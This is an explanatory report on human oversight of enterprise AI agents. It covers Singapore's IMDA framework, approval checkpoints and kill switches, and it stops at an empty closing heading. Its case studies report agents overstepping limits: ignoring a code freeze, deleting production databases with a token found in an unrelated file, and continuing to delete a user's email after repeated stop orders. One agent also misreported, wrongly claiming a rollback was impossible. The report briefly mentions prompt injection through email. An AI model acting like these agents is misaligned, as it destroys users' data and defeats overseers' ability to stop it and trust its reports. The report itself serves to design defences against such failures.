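# Human oversight of high-impact AI agents in companies: what it involves and what Singapore and the EU require

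## What enterprise agents do and how a person can oversee them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and then carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. It can send a letter, change a record or move money, whereas a chatbot only produces text that a person may use or ignore. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision by one or more people, who usually have the authority to change how the system runs or what effects it has. Oversight of a company's agent depends on what the supervisor can see, decide and stop.

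A lender, for instance, might run an email agent that answers customers' questions, a database agent that merges duplicate records and closes dormant accounts, and a loan agent that decides applications for small loans. All three save staff time because they finish work without waiting for anybody, which also makes them awkward to supervise.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which reads its input and works out the next step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other parts. Instructions in ordinary language give the agent its role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or the company's files. Tools connect the model to other systems, and permissions (IMDA calls them access controls) determine which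 tools the agent may use and what it may do with them.

Suppose a customer writes to the email agent to dispute a late fee. The surrounding software passes the message to the model, along with the instructions and any stored information about that customer. The model plans to look up the account, check the fee rules, and write a reply. To look up the account, it outputs a structured request that names a tool and an account number. A separate program checks the request against the agent's permissions and either runs it or refuses. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next request, and the cycle repeats until the reply is sent.

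Most practical oversight happens between the model's request and its execution. The model never accesses the database directly. Its requests go to ordinary software, which can refuse a request or hold it until a person has looked at it. A limit enforced by that software is a system-level control. Telling the model "do not close an account without asking" is only a prompt-level instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

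Mistakes can start in any of these parts. The model may misread what the customer wants, call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input. IMDA warns that an error at one step can grow over later steps. If the database agent mistakes two customers with the same name for one person and merges their records, the error may show up only several steps later, when the next statement goes to the wrong address with the wrong balance.

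### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Some agents work only in a sandbox, a closed environment where their actions can't affect other systems. Others can access the company's internal systems or outside services. An agent that can only read a database has a far smaller action-space than one that can also write to it. Agents that operate a whole computer through its screen and keyboard have the largest action-space, since they can do nearly anything a person using that computer could do.

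Autonomy is how far an agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. It depends on the instructions (a detailed procedure leaves the agent fewer choices than "use your judgement") and on how much a person takes part.

A short list of tools is poor evidence that an agent needs little supervision, because an agent with a small action-space can still have a lot of autonomy. The loan agent may only be able to approve, refuse or refer people's applications, but have complete autonomy in doing so. By contrast, an email agent with access to a dozen systems has little autonomy if a member of staff must approve every draft.

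For a person's part in the work, IMDA sets out four levels. The last column below applies them to the database agent.

| Level in IMDA's framework | What the person does | The database agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Every step waits for a person, even a lookup |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent compares records freely, but a person approves each change |
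| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps and deals with failures | The agent merges and corrects alone, but a person approves deletions |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the actions later | The agent works overnight and an employee reads the log in the morning |

IMDA cites Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, as its source. Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the Knight levels for companies' internal agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work.

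The Knight essay names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore's version has no separate level for the consultant, who provides preferences and expertise when asked while the agent leads the work. A consultant can comment and pause the agent but may be unable to take over. The two scales also differ slightly at their ends. The Knight operator plans the work and asks the agent for help, whereas the person at IMDA's first level approves what the agent proposes. The Knight observer can read activity logs and has one control, an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

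Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A company can make a very able agent ask before each step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple task. Many companies have chosen to limit their agents' autonomy. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Agents have since become able to work unaided for much longer.

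### What each form of oversight can still prevent

A level describes how the company has divided the work, but the timing of intervention matters more for whether a person can act soon enough to be useful. At an approval checkpoint, the agent must wait until a person approves, changes or rejects a proposed action. In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. In after-the-fact review, a person checks actions the agent has already carried out.

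Suppose the email agent has misread a policy and is about to promise refunds to 400 customers who are not entitled to them. A reviewer who rejects the drafts at a checkpoint prevents all 400 promises. Someone monitoring live who notices after the thirtieth message and stops the agent prevents 370. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning prevents none, though the review may prevent a repeat. The company then has to decide whether to honour the promises.

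The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that real-time oversight is potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still prevent harm before an output takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person only after an agent has done something irreversible as "notification rather than control".

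*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval as the strongest form of control. It is also the slowest, and with enough volume it turns into rubber-stamping. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up an argument by Baum and Laux that a person is part of a process if it needs their approval to produce anything. They hold that oversight comes from someone outside the normal chain of events who can correct it, so routine approval is not oversight. That definition may be too strict, since a reviewer who reads each proposal and sometimes refuses is plainly correcting something. But it explains why a company cannot demonstrate oversight merely by having an "approve" button.

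### Reversibility

Intervening late matters more when no one can undo the agent's action. In IMDA's example, an agent that schedules a meeting for the wrong day can move it. An email to someone outside the company cannot be taken back once the recipient has read it. A signed contract or a completed sale creates obligations to another party, so the company cannot simply withdraw.

Many actions fall between reversible and irreversible, and some become harder to reverse over time. If the database keeps the old value, a corrected address is easy to restore until a bank card goes out to the new one. A lender can reverse a mistaken loan refusal in its records within seconds, but the applicant may already have lost the flat. It is therefore useful to ask how long an action stays reversible and whether anyone will check it within that time.

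*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns this into a rule for designers: deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. Some developers already follow a similar rule. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public corpus of specifications for running coding agents without step-by-step prompting and found a human approval step in 36% of them. Those steps were concentrated on actions that were destructive or financial, or that involved live or external systems.

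Approving only the irreversible steps can take little of a person's time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 0.8% of about a million tool calls appeared irreversible. But nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, and the share would be much higher for an agent whose whole job is writing to customers.

According to IMDA, Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as repairs to faulty connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. Dayos excluded the remaining 10%, which includes security changes, from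 the agent's work rather than supervise the agent more closely.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the database agent makes three changes a second, and the employee watching it needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press stop. The agent completes 3 × 20 = 60 changes in that time, even though the employee has done nothing wrong. The number of changes made before the agent stops is its speed multiplied by the employee's reaction time, so there are still 30 if the employee is twice as quick, and 900 if the employee looks away for five minutes.

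One person also cannot review every change before approving it. If each review takes 20 seconds, a reviewer gets through three changes a minute while the agent proposes 180, so keeping up would take 60 reviewers working without a pause. A single reviewer who had to keep pace would have a third of a second for each change and would have to click without reading it.

IMDA says that the speed of agents makes it hard to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm. Better screens or more attentive staff will not close a gap of this size, so the company has to limit the changes an agent can make before a person can step in. It can cap the agent's rate. At one change every 20 seconds, only about one more goes through before the agent stops, but the agent is 60 times slower. The company can also have the agent prepare changes in a holding area, where a person inspects the batch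 before any of it reaches the live database. Or it can let the fast, reversible changes run and hold back the few that nobody could undo.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Even when people have enough time to review an automated system's output, they tend to rely on it too much. This tendency, called automation bias, grows as the system performs better. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. If the loan agent's proposals are right 98 times in 100, approving them without checking will nearly always seem justified. Expertise does not reliably prevent this bias. The EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists of all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

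Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from too many requests or warnings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a form caused by agents, "approval fatigue", in which users approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Automation bias can affect a single decision, whereas fatigue develops over many requests. A company that is worried about an agent and adds a checkpoint to every step will tend to cause both problems.

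### High-impact and high-risk

An action is high-impact, in the ordinary sense, if it is hard to undo or materially affects a person. "High-risk AI system" is a legal category in the EU AI Act that depends mainly on a system's intended use. The law firm DLA Piper describes human oversight as a central requirement for these systems, and notes that data protection law has separately long treated human intervention as a safeguard. High-impact actions and high-risk systems overlap only partly. A database agent could delete every customer record a company holds and still fall outside the legal category, while a loan agent that assesses people's creditworthiness can fall inside it even if it never makes a mistake. A company can use the category to work out its legal duties, but not to decide which of its agents' actions most need human oversight.

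### A working test

Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The EDPS builds on this list and adds what an organisation has to supply, such as training and time for review. In a company, these conditions are easiest to check by asking whether the overseer has five things: information, competence, time, authority and a control that works.

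For the loan agent, information means that the reviewer sees the applicant's documents and the grounds for the proposed decision, not just a score. Competence means knowing enough about lending to recognise a bad decision, and enough about the agent to know where it tends to fail. Time depends on workload, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests giving reviewers a maximum quota for each shift and no other duties.

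Overseers need authority they can use in practice, not just on paper. The same checklist calls for a formal power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, but performance targets can make that power ineffective. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the notices, but management rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy.

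A control works only if using it changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues give a broken stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference. The fault can be harder to see with an agent. For example, a stop command may halt the model but leave requests it has already issued in a queue, where other software will still carry them out.

A weakness in any of the five can make the others ineffective. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Client advisers could override it. According to the EDPS, they had too many cases and too little training, they found the outputs hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. As a result, the advisers could not supervise the algorithm in any meaningful way, although that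 was still formally their role.

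## A production database deleted by a coding agent

A production database holds the live records that a business runs on. Developers normally test changes on a separate development or test database, where mistakes do little harm. Since 2025, several people have reported that a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands, deleted a production database. For two of these incidents, both the customer and the supplier have published accounts, which can be checked against each other. In both incidents, the agent had written rules to follow, but no software enforced them.

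### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice developers call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on the platform and posted about the work on X.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without permission. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was a prompt-level instruction, given to the model only as text, and according to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze. The agent could also reach the live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and production, which SaaStr admits it had not realised.

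On the ninth day, the agent ran the command "npm run db:push" without asking. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts about it. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the definitions in the code, which can delete whole tables. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent reported the loss of records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

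The agent also wrote that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. Lemkin called the agent's false answer a lie. Replit attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the company's documentation on backups.

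Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July, confirming that the agent had deleted production data while working in development and calling this unacceptable. Masad said that Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases, and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a refund and a post-mortem.

The two sides therefore agree on the deletion and on the access that allowed it. The evidence for the number of records and the reason for the command is weaker, because both come from the agent's answers to Lemkin, including the much-quoted line that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results.

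The only checkpoint was an instruction to the agent, and nothing held the command back for confirmation. An operation on a few thousand records normally finishes within seconds, so even a user watching the screen would have learned of the deletion too late to stop it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its production database on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder published a long account that weekend, while the data were still missing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and had given it explicit safety rules.

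The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. To do this, it looked for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also carried authority over everything else in the company's account at Railway, the firm that hosted the database. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give it instructions. By Crane's count, the request deleted the production volume and its backups in nine seconds.

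Railway confirms most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same command and agrees that the token had the widest access Railway offers. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. A Railway employee had already explained this to someone else in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. The employee said that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation.

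Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and backups. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a broad one. Crane says the backups were deleted with the volume because Railway stored them in the same place, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes a post of 27 April in which Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, which supports Railway's account of the backups. Before the recovery, the rental firms had spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

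It is less clear whether PocketOS had switched off a checkpoint of its own. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, argues that Cursor asks the user to approve every action through another company's tools unless the user has exempted them, and guesses that PocketOS had exempted them. But the agent sent its request from the command line, so the rule about other companies' tools may not have applied.

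The main failure was the credential. Railway's API had no checkpoint, the same request could also delete the customer's ordinary backups, and again nothing enforced the rules against destructive commands. The deletion took nine seconds, less than half the 20 that the watching employee needed in the earlier example, and a stop button would have been useless once Railway had accepted the request. The last chance to intervene came slightly earlier, when the agent began searching unrelated files for a password, but somebody would have had to be watching and understand why that mattered.

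More time does not help a person who cannot see what is about to happen. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, had both time and a working stop control but still lost a production database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, his post-mortem, is more detailed than anything from PocketOS, but it is only one party's account. The agent, Claude Code, was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. The file was on Grigorev's old laptop, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, found it odd and stopped the agent.

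Later that evening, while clearing up the duplicates, the agent unpacked the old state file, which listed the real course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead. The command removed the live database and its snapshots, and Amazon's cloud service needed 24 hours to restore them. Grigorev had caught a less serious mistake about an hour earlier, when he had a list to look at, but this time he had only a plausible sentence from the agent.

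### Incident reports as evidence

Reports like these can show that a failure is possible and, when the supplier confirms the details, how it came about. Masad and Abdelwahab both had commercial reasons to play down what happened, which makes their admissions more credible.

The agents' own explanations are much less reliable. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible account from the conversation, and that account may not match what led to the command. This applies to the PocketOS agent's list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a written confession. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and it apologised for destroying "months of work" on an app that Lemkin had been building for nine days. A log of commands, written by software the agent can't edit, is much better evidence of what happened, though it doesn't show why the agent ran them.

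A handful of incidents also cannot show how often agents delete databases. That would require knowing how many times agents have worked with the access needed to delete one, a number nobody publishes. Ten deletions would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had worked with such access 10,000 times, and one in a million if they had done so ten million times. The count of deletions is also unreliable, because a founder with a large following may post about one, while a bank that quickly restores a lost table has good reason to keep quiet.

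Reports of such deletions have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 deleted a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers another alleged deletion, this time of a developer's files. Neither shows whether such deletions are becoming rarer per hour of agents' work, which could well be happening even as the number of reports rises.

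Collections of incidents can introduce new errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The monitor's entries on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and on DataTalks.Club, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), also record losses that the hosting companies reversed. Adding up such entries would give a wrong estimate of the total damage.

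### Controls that fit databases

Databases are easier to protect than most things an agent can access, because engineers have spent decades protecting them from people. Most of the useful controls are system-level controls that predate AI agents. Singapore's framework also recommends this kind of control over written instructions.

**Read-only credentials.** A database checks every command against the rights of the account that sent it. A read-only account can run queries, but a command to change or delete anything returns an error, regardless of the model's reasoning. Read access is enough for much of an agent's work, and the company can add other rights one at a time where they are needed. For example, the lender's database agent could be allowed to correct addresses in the customer table but not to delete the table.

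This protects only against misuse of the credential the agent is supposed to use, and PocketOS's agent used one it had found. Tokens should therefore have narrow permissions, expire quickly, and not be stored in files the agent can open. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that leaves no token on the user's disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool can access.

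Replit's current documentation describes **separate test and production systems**, which Lemkin lacked. The agent can change the development database but can only read production data, through a continuously updated copy called a replica. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags any database change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the database with the changes applied, and waits for approval. Separate systems also need separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the same token gave access to both staging and production. Separation offers little protection in the case of the lender's database agent, because its job is to change live records.

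Software outside the model can test such an agent's command with a dry run. Suppose the agent tries to close every account that has been dormant for five years. The software opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent only when it receives a commit instruction. It runs the command inside the transaction, counts the rows changed, and cancels the transaction. If the lender expected about 40 changes and the count is 40, the real run can go ahead. If the agent has misread a date and the count is 41,000, the software can refuse the command without involving a person. Because records may change between the two runs, the real run should also use a transaction and commit only if the count still matches.

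A count cannot show whether these are the right 40 accounts, so the reviewer needs to see some of them. Some database systems also immediately make structural changes, such as deleting a table, permanent, so the transaction cannot undo them. Deleting a storage volume does not involve rows, so the preview has to name the volume and state whether it belongs to production. Terraform can produce a comparable list of what it is about to remove, which Grigorev needed to see before the second command.

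**Delayed deletion.** The system hides the data when it receives the delete command and erases them only after a waiting period. Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay to the API a week after the PocketOS incident. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with the delay in place the outage might have ended almost immediately. The period has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. Under a 48-hour rule, a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Replit allows seven days for a production database that a user removes. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten the delay.

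Delayed deletion does not cover records that an agent has overwritten, such as two customers merged into one. The company needs point-in-time recovery for those, in which the database keeps a log of every change and replays it onto an older copy, stopping just before the mistake. Users should check what their undo feature restores. According to Replit's current documentation, an ordinary rollback does not change the production database, which has to be restored separately.

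**Backups the agent cannot delete.** A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. In practice that means keeping it in a separate account with its own login, preferably on storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. The backup's age matters as much as its location. While PocketOS was working from its three-month-old backup, Crane had to help customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and calendars.

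The company should also test whether the backup can be restored. Grigorev now has software that builds a new database from the night's backup every morning at about three, runs a simple query to see whether it works, and keeps it in reserve until the next day.

**Approval outside the model.** Because some deletions are legitimate, a person can decide which to allow. The agent's account has no permission to delete. It can only submit a request to a separate service, which stores the exact command, shows it to a reviewer with the result of the dry run, and runs it under the service's own credential if the reviewer approves. If the agent changes the command afterwards, the approval no longer applies. If the agent skips the request and tries to delete directly, the database returns an error. In Lemkin's case, and in another where an email agent deleted messages from its user's inbox, no such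 control enforced the instructions given to the agent.

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent that can call the API can usually supply the name too. Email is no better if the agent can read the mailbox. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot access, from a reviewer who gets few enough requests to read each one.

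## An inbox deleted by an email agent

Replit's and PocketOS's databases were gone before anyone could react, but in February 2026 an email agent reportedly kept deleting messages for several minutes while its user watched and told it to stop. The user was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers, connect to their email and files, and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Yue ran it on a Mac mini.

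### What Yue asked for and what the agent did

The agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots. Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on what Yue called a toy inbox.

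In the screenshots, the agent searches the inbox and then turns to trashing everything older than 15 February that is not on a keep list, which it labels a "nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. Yue stopped it by running to the Mac mini and killing its processes there.

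Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts it at hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told a technology congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The screenshots suggest less damage, since the agent planned to spare recent messages and those on the keep list. It also referred to trashing messages, which Gmail normally keeps in the trash for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

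Nearly all of this comes from Yue's posts. Krebs on Security (2026) and the other news reports mostly repeat them, and there is no supplier's account to compare them with, as there was from Replit and Railway. But OpenClaw's developers changed its stop feature within days, and the change closely fits what the screenshots show.

### How the instruction disappeared

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window has to hold the user's instructions, the agent's own commands and every email it has opened. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, as a conversation nears the limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact. The full history stays on disk, but the model receives only the shortened version on its next turn.

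According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. If so, the instruction was still in a file on the Mac mini while the model worked without it.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an average email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the window. A real inbox fills the window after about 400 emails, and the instruction, as one of the oldest messages, is among the first to be summarized. Yue could not have found this fault by repeating the test on the toy inbox.

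The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the saved summary. A model can also break a rule that is still in its context, as Replit's agent apparently did with a code freeze that its user kept repeating. For both failures, a company needs software outside the model that blocks the action.

Afterwards the agent told Yue that she had a right to be upset, and wrote the rule into a memory file that survives compaction. That is a better place for the rule, but it is still a prompt-level instruction, and the agent can edit the file.

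OpenClaw does have a system-level control for commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, software on the machine that runs the commands can check each one against a list of permitted programs and hold it until the user approves. By default, the software blocks the command if it cannot reach anyone for approval. Compaction does not affect these rules because they are stored in a settings file, not in the conversation. Users can switch the approvals off, and it is unclear how Yue had set them.

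One email program may both search an inbox and delete from it, so a user who adds it to the list of permitted programs by name has permitted both. The list entry can instead specify which arguments the program may receive, so that searches run without approval and deletions require it.

### Why the stop messages failed

According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, when a message arrives while the agent is working, the software by default passes it to the model at the next step. The model then has to treat the message as an order to stop and issue no more commands. The software itself recognises a few exact phrases and aborts the run when it receives one. Yue's longer messages apparently did not match any of these phrases, though commenters told her that a plain "stop" would have.

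The release notes for the next version, OpenClaw (2026), add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases. The Openclaw Newsletter listed that version in the same issue that reported Yue's incident. All three of Yue's orders are on the list today. But a message still has to match a phrase exactly, so "stop deleting my emails", which is not on the list, would go to the model like any other text. Users should not have to remember the right wording while their inbox is disappearing. OpenClaw also has a setting that makes any new message abort the current run, which is safer for an agent that can delete things.

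A background process that the agent has started may keep running even after a recognised stop phrase. OpenClaw's instructions for ending such a process are to ask the agent to kill it. If the process is a script looping through an inbox, the user again relies on the agent to obey.

Killing the processes on the Mac mini worked because the operating system ended them regardless of what the model was doing. Yue saw and understood the problem, had the right to intervene and had time to type four messages, but she had no control that worked from where she was. A company's agent usually runs in a data centre, so nobody can rush to the machine to stop it.

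### Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw

In May 2026, IMDA applied its wider framework for agents to this product. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, and its recommendations are voluntary. IMDA advises against using the unmodified open-source version in mission-critical environments. For a company, these include core production systems and any systems that handle sensitive data. The lender's customer mailbox would be one such environment.

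The reasons are mostly about security. OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, over 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. By default, the agent has the same access as the user account that installed it. In a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from anyone present. An email agent also reads messages from strangers, which can contain instructions meant for the model, a technique known as prompt injection.

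IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, so that a fault in a calendar agent, for example, cannot affect the mailbox. It also advises that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, including deleting critical data and sending messages outside the organisation. Software should enforce this requirement where possible, because a rule in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) repeats this advice for organisations in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

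IMDA also wants companies to test the human check itself. In its example, a tester asks the agent to "clean up the folder" and confirms that it pauses to show a preview and waits before deleting any files. The tester should also refuse the deletion to see what the agent does next, and repeat the test within a long, multi-step task. Yue's trial on a toy inbox did not include a long task. The lender could run the test on a copy of a full mailbox, large enough to trigger compaction several times.

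IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts. Someone who restarts the machine to stop the agent in an emergency may therefore also erase the record of what it did. Crawford has called for an end-to-end audit of agents' actions, so that companies cannot simply blame the algorithm, but such an audit is impossible without the logs.

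IMDA acknowledges that these limits make a personal assistant less useful, because its usefulness comes largely from how much it can access. IMDA asks that broad access be a deliberate choice rather than an unexamined default.

### Controls that fit email

The strictest control that still leaves an email agent useful is to let it write drafts but not send them. An employee opens each draft, checks it and sends it. The screen should show the recipient and any attachments as prominently as the text, because a well-written email can still go to the wrong customer.

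Microsoft's programming interface for mail has separate permissions for writing drafts and sending, whereas Gmail's standard permission for composing covers both. To let the agent draft emails in Gmail without being able to send them, the lender would need a small service between the agent and the mailbox. The service would hold the mailbox credential and give the agent only two functions, "read" and "create draft".

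If drafts would take too much staff time, the company can hold outgoing messages in a queue that the agent cannot change, where an employee can cancel them before they are sent. Suppose the email agent from the first section wrongly promises refunds to 400 customers. At one message every three seconds, it finishes in 20 minutes. If each message is held for 30 minutes, an employee who notices before the first one leaves can cancel all 400. Without the delay, 200 would already have been sent after ten minutes. The delay only helps if somebody checks the queue or software raises an alarm, for instance when many messages contain the word "refund".

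Limits on recipients and volume work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. The mail service can let the agent reply only to the address on the customer's file, which also stops a prompt injection from making it forward documents to a stranger. The service can also hold everything above 50 recipients an hour until a person has checked it, so 350 of the 400 promises would have waited. The limit has to count recipients rather than messages, since a single email can go to all 400.

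The agent can archive mail already in the mailbox instead of deleting it. An archived message leaves the inbox but stays searchable, and restoring it takes seconds. If Yue's agent had only been able to archive, its "nuclear option" would have cleared the inbox without losing any mail. The agent should not have permission to empty the trash, and a company can also keep a separate copy of all incoming mail. Archiving can still leave a customer without an answer if the agent archives a complaint that nobody has read, and the lender may not find out until the customer writes again.

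### A stop that does not go through the agent

IMDA says that a kill switch should sit in a separate layer of software that the agent cannot reach or change. For email, the most dependable kill switch cuts off the agent's access. IMDA suggests never giving the agent a real credential. The agent sends each request with a placeholder, which an intermediary service replaces with the real credential. When an employee presses stop, the intermediary refuses all further requests, so even if the agent keeps requesting deletions, none reach the mailbox.

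The company should also revoke the credential in case the agent has found a copy, as PocketOS's agent did with a token. Some services keep accepting a token they have already issued until it expires, which can take an hour. The same button should freeze the queue of outgoing mail and end any background processes. It has to work from a phone, for more than one person, and without using the agent's chat. The lender can test the button by pressing it during a task and counting the actions that still go through.

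The EU AI Act mentions a "stop" button for high-risk systems. A button that only sent the model a message would work only if the model acted on it. A company that suspects an employee of misusing the mail system disables the account rather than relying on the employee to stop when asked. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks whether models could become able to undermine human control so much that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut them down, which is a further reason not to depend on a model's cooperation.

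### After a message has left

A stop control cannot recall an email once another company's server has accepted it. Outlook's recall function, for example, works only within the sender's own organisation. If the lender's agent emails one customer's balance to another customer of the same name, the lender can ask the recipient to delete the email, but the recipient may already have read or forwarded it.

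A mistaken promise can do harm even if the lender corrects it the next day. A customer who expects a refund may spend the money that evening. If a message triggers an automatic process at another firm, such as paying an invoice, the consequences can begin before anyone reads it.

The lender can then only limit the damage. It has to find everyone who received the message, tell them what was wrong and decide what it owes them. It needs the exact text and the full list of recipients to do this, so the agent should not have permission to delete sent mail.

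## How well people catch mistakes when they approve what AI proposes

Many of the controls for databases and email end with a person who approves or refuses an action. That only helps if the person notices mistakes. Grigorev read what the agent was about to do, thought it logical, and let it delete the course platform. Researchers can find out how often people miss mistakes by looking at what they approve in ordinary use, or by running experiments in which the researchers know beforehand which proposals are wrong.

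### What people approve in practice

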